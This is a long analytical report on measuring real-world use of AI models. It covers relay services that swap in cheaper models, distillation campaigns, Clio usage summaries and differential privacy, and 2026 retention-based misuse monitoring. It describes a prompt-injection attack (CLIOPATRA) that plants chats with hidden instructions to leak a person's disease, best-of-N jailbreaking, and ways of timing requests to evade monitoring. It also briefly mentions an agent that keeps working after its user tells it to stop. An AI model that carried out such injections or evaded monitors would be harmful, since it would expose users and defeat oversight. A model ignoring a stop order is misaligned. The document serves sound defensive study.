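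The largest gap appeared at endpoints that had passed the fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the three services, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. A shared supplier, or a quirk in how the test questions reached this model, also seems possible because the three scores were so close. Other results were much better, and on science and mathematics questions one service averaged less than 3 points below the official APIs.

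A relay that passes such tests may still be cheating. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed, cheaper version, but they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the two sets of answers did little better than chance when the compressed version handled only a fifth of requests. A seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Paying more does not protect buyers either, since the CISPA study found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy.

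The audit took place between September and December 2025 and included no Anthropic models. Its failure rate of 45.83 per cent is based on only three services, so it cannot be generalised to the 80,000 relays that Team Cymru counted.

### Reports about a model the developer never served

If relays substitute models, outside research may describe a model that the named developer never ran. Zhang and colleagues found the addresses of the 17 services in the code for 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The search began with papers from two 2024 conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API used at least one shadow API.

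Safety results from these services can be wrong in either direction. The researchers disguised harmful requests to get past the models' refusals, then scored how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the three services, so a paper that relied on those services would have made Gemini look safer than it was. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one service, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

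It can also be hard to tell which model is behind an incident report. Suppose a newspaper prints a screenshot in which "GPT-5" recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and OpenAI finds no such conversation in its records. The request may have come through a pooled account in someone else's name, OpenAI may have deleted the text, or another model may have written the answer. An assessor could therefore be wrong to count the report against GPT-5, or to dismiss it because OpenAI has no record. The user can help by supplying the web address the software connected to, the model name it requested and the date. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the same details and archive the raw answers.

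Substitution also means that counting every relay customer as a user of the advertised model will overestimate that model's hidden use. A request sold as GPT-5 but answered by GLM-4-9B, for example, is not part of GPT-5's deployment distribution.

### Two hundred people behind one account

This example uses invented numbers to show how a relay affects a developer's own records. A developer has 1,000 accounts. Each of the first 999 has one user, and 600 of these users live in the United States and none in China. The last account has an American billing address and belongs to a relay. Two hundred people share it, 170 of them in China and none in the United States. Each person sends ten requests a day.

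| | In the developer's records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,199 |
| Users in the United States | 601 (60 per cent) | 600 (50 per cent) |
| Users in China | 0 | 170 (14 per cent) |
| Average requests per user per day | 12 | 10 |
| Requests per day from the busiest user | 2,000 | 10 |

The developer attributes a sixth of all its requests to one American user. It may still have the text of those requests, and a large number in Chinese would suggest that something is wrong. But an evaluator who samples one conversation per account, to stop heavy users from dominating the sample, would include only one of the 200 people sharing the account.

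Relays also make the number of safety flags on an account a less reliable sign of misuse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and the developer suspends any account that collects ten flags in 30 days. An ordinary user who sends 300 requests in that time can expect 0.3 false flags. A relay account shared by 200 such users sends 60,000 requests and can expect 60 false flags, so the developer will almost certainly suspend it even if all 200 users are harmless.

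Suppose that one of the account's 200 users is trying to write attack software, and that the classifier correctly flags three of his ten daily requests. After 30 days the account has about 150 flags, of which 90 are his, but nothing in the records connects those 90 to one person. If the developer adjusts for the account's size by calculating the share of requests flagged, it finds a rate of 0.25 per cent, while his own rate is 30 per cent. A relay that spread his requests over 20 accounts would make him even harder to detect, unless the developer monitored across accounts.

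When the developer bans the account, it cuts off one attacker and 199 other people. A lawful wrapper could have supplied an identifier for the user responsible, but a relay exists to conceal its users. Some of the 199 knew they were breaking the developer's terms, while others may have thought they were buying from an authorised reseller. The ban may not keep the attacker out for long, because in the networks Anthropic describes, a new account replaces each banned one. He would return with a clean history, and the developer's records would show that one American customer had left and another had joined.

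### Traffic from people copying the model

Some relay customers collect a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the major American developers forbid others from distilling them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

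Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It competes with the firms it accused and supports export controls on China. MeriTalk reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including these three, of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

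Copying distorts a developer's data on what people use a model for. A request for careful data analysis looks like ordinary office work, and Anthropic recognised such requests as copying only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Until a developer notices such a pattern, its statistics overstate demand for data analysis. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An evaluator studying that model's first day would have seen an unusual amount of coding and tool use, with no sign that one company was responsible for much of it.

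### Remedies and their costs

Identity checks make pooled accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says an individual must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must supply details such as its legal name. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company may ask for a copy of a government ID and makes no exceptions. These checks should hinder a network that needs 20,000 accounts much more than one that needs ten. But they identify only the person who opened an account, and in the example above one passport would cover 200 people.

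Most of the privacy loss from identity checks falls on honest customers. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents for Anthropic, and student cards and employee badges are not accepted. Customers without a passport or driving licence may lose access, and those who fear a leak may turn to a relay that requires no documents but whose operator can read every prompt.

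Regional enforcement fails because relays hide where users are. The 304 relays in Team Cymru's cluster were in the United States, so a developer that checked only where requests came from would have taken their users for American customers. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* describes a US House committee report that found Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American developers tightened their controls.

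Governments can instead restrict access by nationality, but this burdens lawful customers heavily. In 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence for access by any foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the grounds for such a broad rule were unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Companies that obey such a rule have to sort their staff by citizenship, but a relay can avoid this by not asking users their nationality.

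Team Cymru has given the addresses of the relays it found to the AI companies affected, and Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Such lists go out of date as operators move. A hosting company may also rent a former relay's address to an innocent customer, who then finds it blocked. No host had more than about 11 per cent of the relays, so no single host could remove most of them.

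A developer can use the same list of known relays to correct its statistics. If it marks accounts that connect from them as "end user unknown", it can leave those accounts out of user counts and country figures and report their volume separately. Leaving the accounts open would preserve their history for investigators. But the developer would then be knowingly serving people its own terms exclude, and possibly helping a competitor copy its model.

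Acting against sellers avoids putting customers through the identity checks. The sellers are not always hard to find. According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, one occupant of a Beijing office building told reporters that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to American models. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue such sellers, who advertise openly. Investigators can also trace payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) argues that cryptocurrency helps sustain the market, though Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency payments.

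Stopping resellers is difficult. Many take yuan through Chinese payment apps, which cryptocurrency tracing would not reach, and American courts have little power over a seller in Beijing. Closures also harm customers. Four of the 17 services in the CISPA study had shut down by the time the paper was finished, and researchers who depended on them lost access partway through their work.

### Whether the restrictions create the market

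Critics can argue that developers and governments caused much of this problem themselves. A researcher in Shanghai who could buy access from OpenAI would have little need for a stranger's account. When she is blocked, she keeps using the models through a relay, and OpenAI has someone else's account details instead of hers. Each new check on honest customers also gives relays another selling point. The CISPA study offers some support for this view, since most of the researchers behind its 187 papers worked in places such as China where developers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing demand through academic prices, sponsored access and joint projects in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the queries.

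Defenders of the restrictions can reply that relays sell discounts and concealment as well as access. A discount of over 90 per cent would attract customers in any country, and a developer could not match it without giving its service away. Developers also forbid rivals everywhere to copy their models, so a company that wanted to copy Claude would have to hide even if Anthropic opened its service to China. Cimpanu adds that criminals use relays to disguise activity from hacked accounts and to run illegal services, such as apps that make fake nude images.

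Opening official access in blocked countries would probably draw ordinary users away from relays, but not people who want a steep discount or need to hide. A safety flag on a relay account would then be stronger evidence of misuse, and a ban would hurt fewer harmless people. However, Anthropic excludes China for national security reasons, which better usage statistics would not address. If a developer opened its service in a country it had previously excluded, Team Cymru or a similar company could measure how many people left the relays by counting connections from that country to known relays before and after the change.

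## Measuring what people use a model for without reading their conversations

After listing the routes, an assessor estimates what people do on each one, such as how much of the use is legal research and how much is coding. These estimates supply the shares *w*ᵢ in the formula for the overall failure rate. Even a developer that holds the conversations cannot simply have staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, point out that people send millions of messages a day, many containing personal or business secrets, and that some of the material would distress reviewers. They built a system at Anthropic in which models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups.

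### How Clio works

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is called a facet. For the associate with the break clause, the main facet might be "check whether a break clause in a commercial lease is enforceable". Clio instructs the model to leave out names and other private details, so the facet should not include the client's name.

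A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the summaries into groups. It picks starting centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which can be in the thousands. The associate's conversation would probably end up in a group with others about commercial leases.

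Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from legal work in general down to leases.

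Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so expense is no reason for a developer to skip it.

A task's measured share of use depends on whether the analyst samples conversations or answers. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations and sometimes sampled the model's answers, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose 90 lawyers each ask one question, and 10 others each work through a contract over 20 answers. Contract work makes up 10 per cent of the conversations but 69 per cent of the answers. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who combines shares from one method with failure rates from the other will get the wrong overall failure rate.

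### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio on conversations whose topics were already known, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 of them in 15 languages, spread over 20 topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set, about topics such as drug manufacture and extremism, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the model's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples, but these are also the topics that matter most to a safety evaluator.

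Staff also checked real conversations by hand, judging 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate and finding that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. An error of that size hardly affects a category that makes up a tenth of all use, but it can badly distort a small one. If 3 per cent of all conversations are misplaced and one in thirty of those lands in a category that really makes up 0.1 per cent of use, they add another 0.1 per cent and the category appears to be twice its true size.

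These tests covered only the topics of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises against also asking Clio how often the model misbehaved, which an evaluator might want to do to get the failure rates *f*ᵢ as well as the shares. When the model that reads the conversations is asked what the assistant did wrong, it will find a fault in every one, however small. The group descriptions then exaggerate further, so that ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the free-form groups only to understand what each category contains.

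### How Anthropic uses the method now

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an AI evaluation non-profit. Each group wrote its own questions, Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the descriptions and counts. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, most often when they wanted professional guidance, such as on law or finance. This finding helps in judging how serious a failure would be, which a list of topics alone does not show.

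The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the conversations. The outside groups therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

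Anthropic used to analyse one week of conversations at a time for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work and elsewhere. It now samples some conversations every day, which matters because use varies from day to day. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* found that personal use rises from about 35 per cent of chats on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. It also found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

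### Which routes the large studies cover

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), Google's first large study, used 15 million interactions. According to PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs* (2026), they date from 6 to 19 April 2026, which includes the tax deadline. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as usual on 14 and 15 April. If the same was true of Gemini, those two days alone would double the average rate of tax questions for the fortnight. An evaluator measuring how often people rely on Gemini for tax advice would also need a figure from another month.

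The studies also differ in the routes they sample, as the table below shows. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* lists several kinds of use that ATLAS leaves out, including use of some products with billions of users. Anthropic's March 2026 report used one million conversations, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026).

| Study | Use sampled | Use left out |
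|---|---|---|
| Clio (2024) | Claude.ai, free and Pro accounts | Business subscriptions, the API |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | Claude.ai and the direct API, 5–12 February | Cloud platforms |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Claude chat, Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office tasks), Claude Code (its coding agent) and the direct API | Cloud platforms |
| Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers (2026) | Claude.ai and Claude Code, consumer accounts | Business subscriptions, the API |
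| ATLAS (2026) | Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, Gemini API | Workspace, Translate, AI Overviews, enterprise platforms, agentic coding |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT (2025) | ChatGPT | The API and other firms' products built on it |
| OpenRouter's token study | Requests to many developers' models through OpenRouter | Developers' own apps, direct connections to their APIs |

None of these studies would include the associate's question about the lease if she asked it through a product on Amazon Bedrock, though all of Anthropic's studies could include it if she asked it in her personal Claude account.

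OpenRouter's figures are the hardest to compare with the rest because they count tokens, which gives busy agents even more weight than counting requests would. Token counts help estimate computing costs, but they are a poor measure of how many people depend on the answers.

Anthropic can see more of an agent's work in Claude Code than on its public API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* explains that the company can link requests across Claude Code sessions, and so follow a job from start to finish, because Claude Code is its own product. On the public API, it analysed each tool call separately and could not reconstruct how the calls fitted together. If a legal product searched for cases, drafted a document and filed it with a court, Anthropic could count the filing as a consequential action but could not tell whether the model had checked the cases first. Its detailed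 knowledge of how agents behave over a long job therefore comes mainly from coding. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people.

### An attack on usage summaries

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to score the text at each stage. The model had judged 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly. Private information appeared in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations and about 1.5 per cent of the summaries. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4 out of 5 for privacy.

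That test did not include anyone trying to extract private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and attacked it. Their attacker knows that a particular man is 47 and has a cough, and wants to know what disease he has told the chatbot about. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention a 47-year-old man with a cough, so that Clio is likely to group them with his. Each chat contains hidden instructions telling the first model inside Clio to copy a phrase unchanged and the next to include the medical history in the group's description. If Clio requires at least 50 conversations per group, it keeps this group only if the man's own chat joins it, and the description may then name his disease.

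The researchers tried this on 100 invented patients, mixed in with 1,000 WildChat conversations. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 patients, compared with 22 for someone who guessed from age, sex and one symptom. An attacker who guessed only when a description matched the patient made 17 guesses, all correct. The paper's headline figure of up to 65 per cent comes from a version of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of open models that Anthropic had not designed the instructions for.

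Larger samples gave better protection. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease of only 2 patients in 100. This is still a serious failure for those two patients, since the attacker could be confident of the answer.

Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had successfully extracted a disease. More than half received the top privacy score, because the checking model looked for names and places and treated age, sex and illness as general information. This also weakens Anthropic's original test, which used the same kind of check to measure how private the descriptions were.

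Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. These are good reasons to doubt that the attack is a practical threat. If a study samples one conversation in 400, for example, the attacker needs about 20,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled.

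However, the defence depends on details that can change. The Economic Index now samples every day, so an attacker would not have to guess the dates. Clio requires a minimum number of accounts, but one network in the copying campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2026 had more than 20,000. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before it runs.

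Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the pilot's results. In two weeks they identified no users, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked from the published descriptions and planted no chats, so their result does not contradict *CLIOPATRA*. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

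### Differential privacy

A fixed minimum fails against planted chats because one person's conversation can decide whether a group appears. Differential privacy limits the difference any one person can make. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other does not. A procedure *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

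Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε is 1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows and however many chats they have planted. But privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If a developer published new results from the same people every week with ε = 1, the guarantee for the year would be only ε = 52 by the simplest calculation, which is almost no protection.

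*Urania* (2025), a project involving Google researchers, was the first system to summarise chatbot conversations with a guarantee of differential privacy. It uses a differentially private method to group conversations, then describes each group with keywords that several conversations share, so a detail from only one conversation should not appear in the description.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, 48 per cent of the cautious attacker's guesses were right at ε = 25 and 65 per cent at ε = 50, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. Both settings are much too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee, but they still made the attack less reliable, partly because the added noise sometimes produced the wrong disease. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so an independent test would be welcome. The protection also means that Urania covers fewer of the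 topics in the data than a system without the guarantee.

Google has also worked on processing usage data inside secure hardware, which protects conversations from the developer's own staff. A sealed area of a processor can run an analysis without letting the machine's operator read the data, and outsiders can verify which program it ran. The published results can still reveal private information, so secure hardware works best together with differential privacy.

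### Why a group of five disappears

A simple case shows the conflict between privacy and safety most clearly. A developer counts the users in each group, counting each user only once. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to every count and publishes a group only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold *T*.

If a group has one member, its appearance would reveal that the person is in the data, so the chance of publishing it must be no more than δ. The noise would have to exceed *T* − 1, which happens with probability ½ exp(−ε(*T* − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

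*T* = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, *T* is about 14. A group of 20 people will almost always appear in the results, a group of 14 will appear slightly less than half the time, and a group of five has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of appearing. If the developer published new results every week for a year, the group of five would have about a 1 in 350 chance of appearing at least once.

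The rule that protects five people with a rare disease also hides five people who are trying to make a pathogen more infectious, because it depends only on the size of the group. The developer could raise ε to 5, which lowers the threshold to about 3.6 and makes the group of five almost certain to appear. But any one user's presence in the data could then make a result 148 times as likely.

Sampling often removes such a group before any threshold applies. Suppose people have 100 million conversations in a month and the developer samples 250,000, or one in 400. If the five people have 100 relevant conversations in total, the sample has a 78 per cent chance of containing none of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which will improve privacy but make the published statistics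 even less informative about rare uses.

The threshold is needed because the group names come from the conversations, so the appearance of a name reveals something about them. The developer can avoid the threshold by deciding in advance what to count. If "help with pathogens" is on a fixed list, the developer can publish a noisy count for it every time, even when the true count is zero. With ε = 1, the noise will be at most 3 in either direction about 95 per cent of the time, so a true count of 5 would usually be published as a number between 2 and 8.

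Because of the noise, a count of 2 could mean five people or none. Mistakes by the model that sorts the conversations may matter more. If it wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless users, a million users produce about 100 false cases, and five real ones would not noticeably change the total. A fixed list also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of, which Anthropic built Clio partly to find.

Published usage statistics are therefore more reliable for measuring the shares of common uses than for detecting rare harms. The absence of a group about pathogens is almost no evidence that nobody asked about them. For enforcement, Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

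### Consent and reuse

People who use a chatbot have not necessarily agreed to take part in research. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. For the Claude Code part of the pilot, it used only sessions from people who had let the company use their data to improve its models. It could apply the same rule to every study, but it would then lose the conversations of everyone who refuses, and the rule would still not protect third parties such as the associate's client.

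A description can also expose someone without naming them. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a group that an outsider could narrow down to twenty real people. Exposing them does little harm if they all like swimming, but much more if they all asked how to end a relationship. The same minimum group size would apply in both cases, so a developer that takes this objection seriously needs higher minimums for sensitive subjects, which are often the ones safety evaluators most want to study.

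Critics can also object that a system built for one purpose tends to acquire others. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, and listed this among its protections against misuse. By June 2026, the Economic Index was comparing use between countries and reporting what people ask at each hour of their local day. For the same report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. When a research study finds signs of misuse, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety staff. Each of these uses has a reasonable purpose, but accepting the first does not mean a user accepts the rest. A developer could meet part of this objection by publishing each new purpose before it starts and letting people opt out.

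Giving up summaries might not make people's conversations more private, because a developer would still need to know how people use its models and might have staff read more conversations or rely on guesses. For common uses, a summary with high minimums and tested protections seems clearly better than either.

### Confidential material from businesses

Business traffic needs stronger protection, because a description without any names may still give away a secret. "Draft documents for the takeover of a lithium mine" could reveal the deal to a rival or a share trader who follows the industry. Annamalai and colleagues also adapted their attack to extract API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a service. They recovered keys from 56 of 100 invented coding requests. Those requests included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier, but real users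 do paste keys into chats.

The original Clio study and the pilot excluded businesses altogether, which protects their secrets but removes much of the use that an evaluator needs to know about. Anthropic describes the traffic on its direct API as mostly business use. The Economic Index reports include this traffic, so anyone using them should keep the API figures separate from those for consumer apps.

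A developer that includes business traffic has to decide who counts as one user. Suppose 3,000 lawyers use a legal-research product through a single API account. If the account counts as one user, a minimum of 50 accounts would exclude any kind of request made only through this product, however many lawyers make it. If each request counts separately, as each conversation does in Urania, these requests easily pass the minimum, but the formal guarantee then protects only individual requests, not a firm whose takeover plans appear in 400 of them. Counting each law firm as one user would work better for both measurement and privacy, but the developer can do that only if the company that runs the product reports which firm each request comes from.

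## Detecting misuse when conversations are not kept

Published usage summaries leave out small groups by design, so a developer that wants to stop a particular attacker has to examine individual requests and accounts. But many business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping any of their text. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that their most capable models needed closer monitoring than those contracts allowed. Between June and September they announced three different arrangements for this monitoring.

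### What a check on one request misses

A safety classifier can check each request as it arrives and block it without storing anything, which is enough when the request is dangerous on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a harder case. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might routinely ask either question, but someone who asks both may be preparing for a break-in.

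Some invented numbers show how much the earlier questions matter. Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each of a series of questions. After one question, the odds that the user is preparing an attack are about 1 to 50,000, too low to justify blocking the question. If the questions were independent evidence, each would double the odds, to about 1 to 98 after ten questions and 10 to 1 in favour of an attack after twenty. Real questions are not independent, since a security tester might ask the same twenty, so the odds would rise more slowly. Software that keeps no record of earlier questions cannot combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 1 to 50,000 however many questions the user asks.

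Attackers can also exploit the fact that conversations are not kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until the model complies. A classifier that sees only one variation at a time treats each as a first attempt. If each variation had a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tried 300 would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

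Some of these failures involve no attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. Theft of a customer's API key is also hard to spot from single requests, because the thief's requests use a valid key. The developer can detect the theft from a change in the account's behaviour, but needs a record of the earlier behaviour to notice the change.

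### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention removes most of that record, but not all of it. Anthropic's standard arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, covers only some API features. Anthropic keeps batch requests for 29 days, data from code that Claude runs on Anthropic's machines for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It generally does not block customers with zero data retention from using these features, so the company behind the associate's legal-research product could have such a contract and still leave a thousand leases in Anthropic's file storage. Mistral's *Zero data retention* sets a similar limit, covering only calls that do not need stored content.

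Anthropic and OpenAI also make exceptions for suspicious material. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

A developer can also count classifier alarms without keeping the text. This catches an attacker who sets off the classifier ten times, but misses one who asks twenty questions that each look harmless. The developer could instead store a numerical score for every request, but it would have to decide in advance what to score, and could not go back to the text when a new method of attack appeared. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information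 over time. The three arrangements of 2026 differ in where that information is kept and who may look at it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. By November the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six versions of Fable and Mythos. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up for these models or stay with older ones.

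Automated systems analyse the stored text together instead of one request at a time. By default, no one at Anthropic can read it. If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and what the law requires it to keep.

Anthropic's retention rule applies on every cloud platform, but Anthropic does not always receive the text. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud provider keeps the text, and on Bedrock, AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access. An assessor who reads that Anthropic requires retention "on every platform" could easily and mistakenly conclude that Anthropic can examine all of this traffic.

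InfoQ (2026) reports that three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because of a US export control directive. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) says that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the retention rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, also declined because it would not allow its private questions to be stored. The rule was intended to improve safety monitoring, but it also prevented this independent test of the model.

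Keeping conversations for thirty days is a compromise. An attacker who knows the limit can wait five weeks between steps, so that each step is deleted before the next one happens. Keeping conversations longer would help catch more of these attacks, but it would mean storing more confidential text at any time.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage the customer controls, or go to OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to restrict the account. Its staff do not see the text even after an alert.

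A customer that disagrees with a decision can investigate in its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations, so it may have to give up some privacy to appeal. For example, OpenAI's software might flag a lawyer who is defending an accused hacker and has asked the model to explain her client's code. The best evidence of her innocence is the conversation, which she may not be free to disclose without her client's permission.

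According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI planned to begin the wider rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. By early November, its developer documentation described Private Safety Processing as an option and referred customers to an appendix of that paper.

The documentation also describes two versions of the arrangement, making it more complicated than the preview suggested. In one, zero data retention continues and the customer must set up its own storage. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody reads them unless the law requires it. OpenAI had promised in the preview that customers would control the keys for content on its infrastructure, but the documentation's description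 of Private Retention does not mention who holds them. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. If it sampled one request in ten, the log would contain about two of an attacker's twenty harmless-looking questions, and the software might well miss the pattern.

OpenAI also has a stronger power, which it calls Safety Retention. It can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep that customer's flagged content and have staff read it, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to a bank with one employee who is acting suspiciously, but if the customer itself is the attacker, the notice warns it in time to stop or move elsewhere.

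### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September Anthropic announced an arrangement for customers who could not accept the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it. Eight members of a security group for large financial institutions worked on questions such as who holds the data and the keys and when a person may look at the content, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

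Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and other serious misuse. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. Anthropic does not require review by its own employees. It does not charge for EFS, although the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

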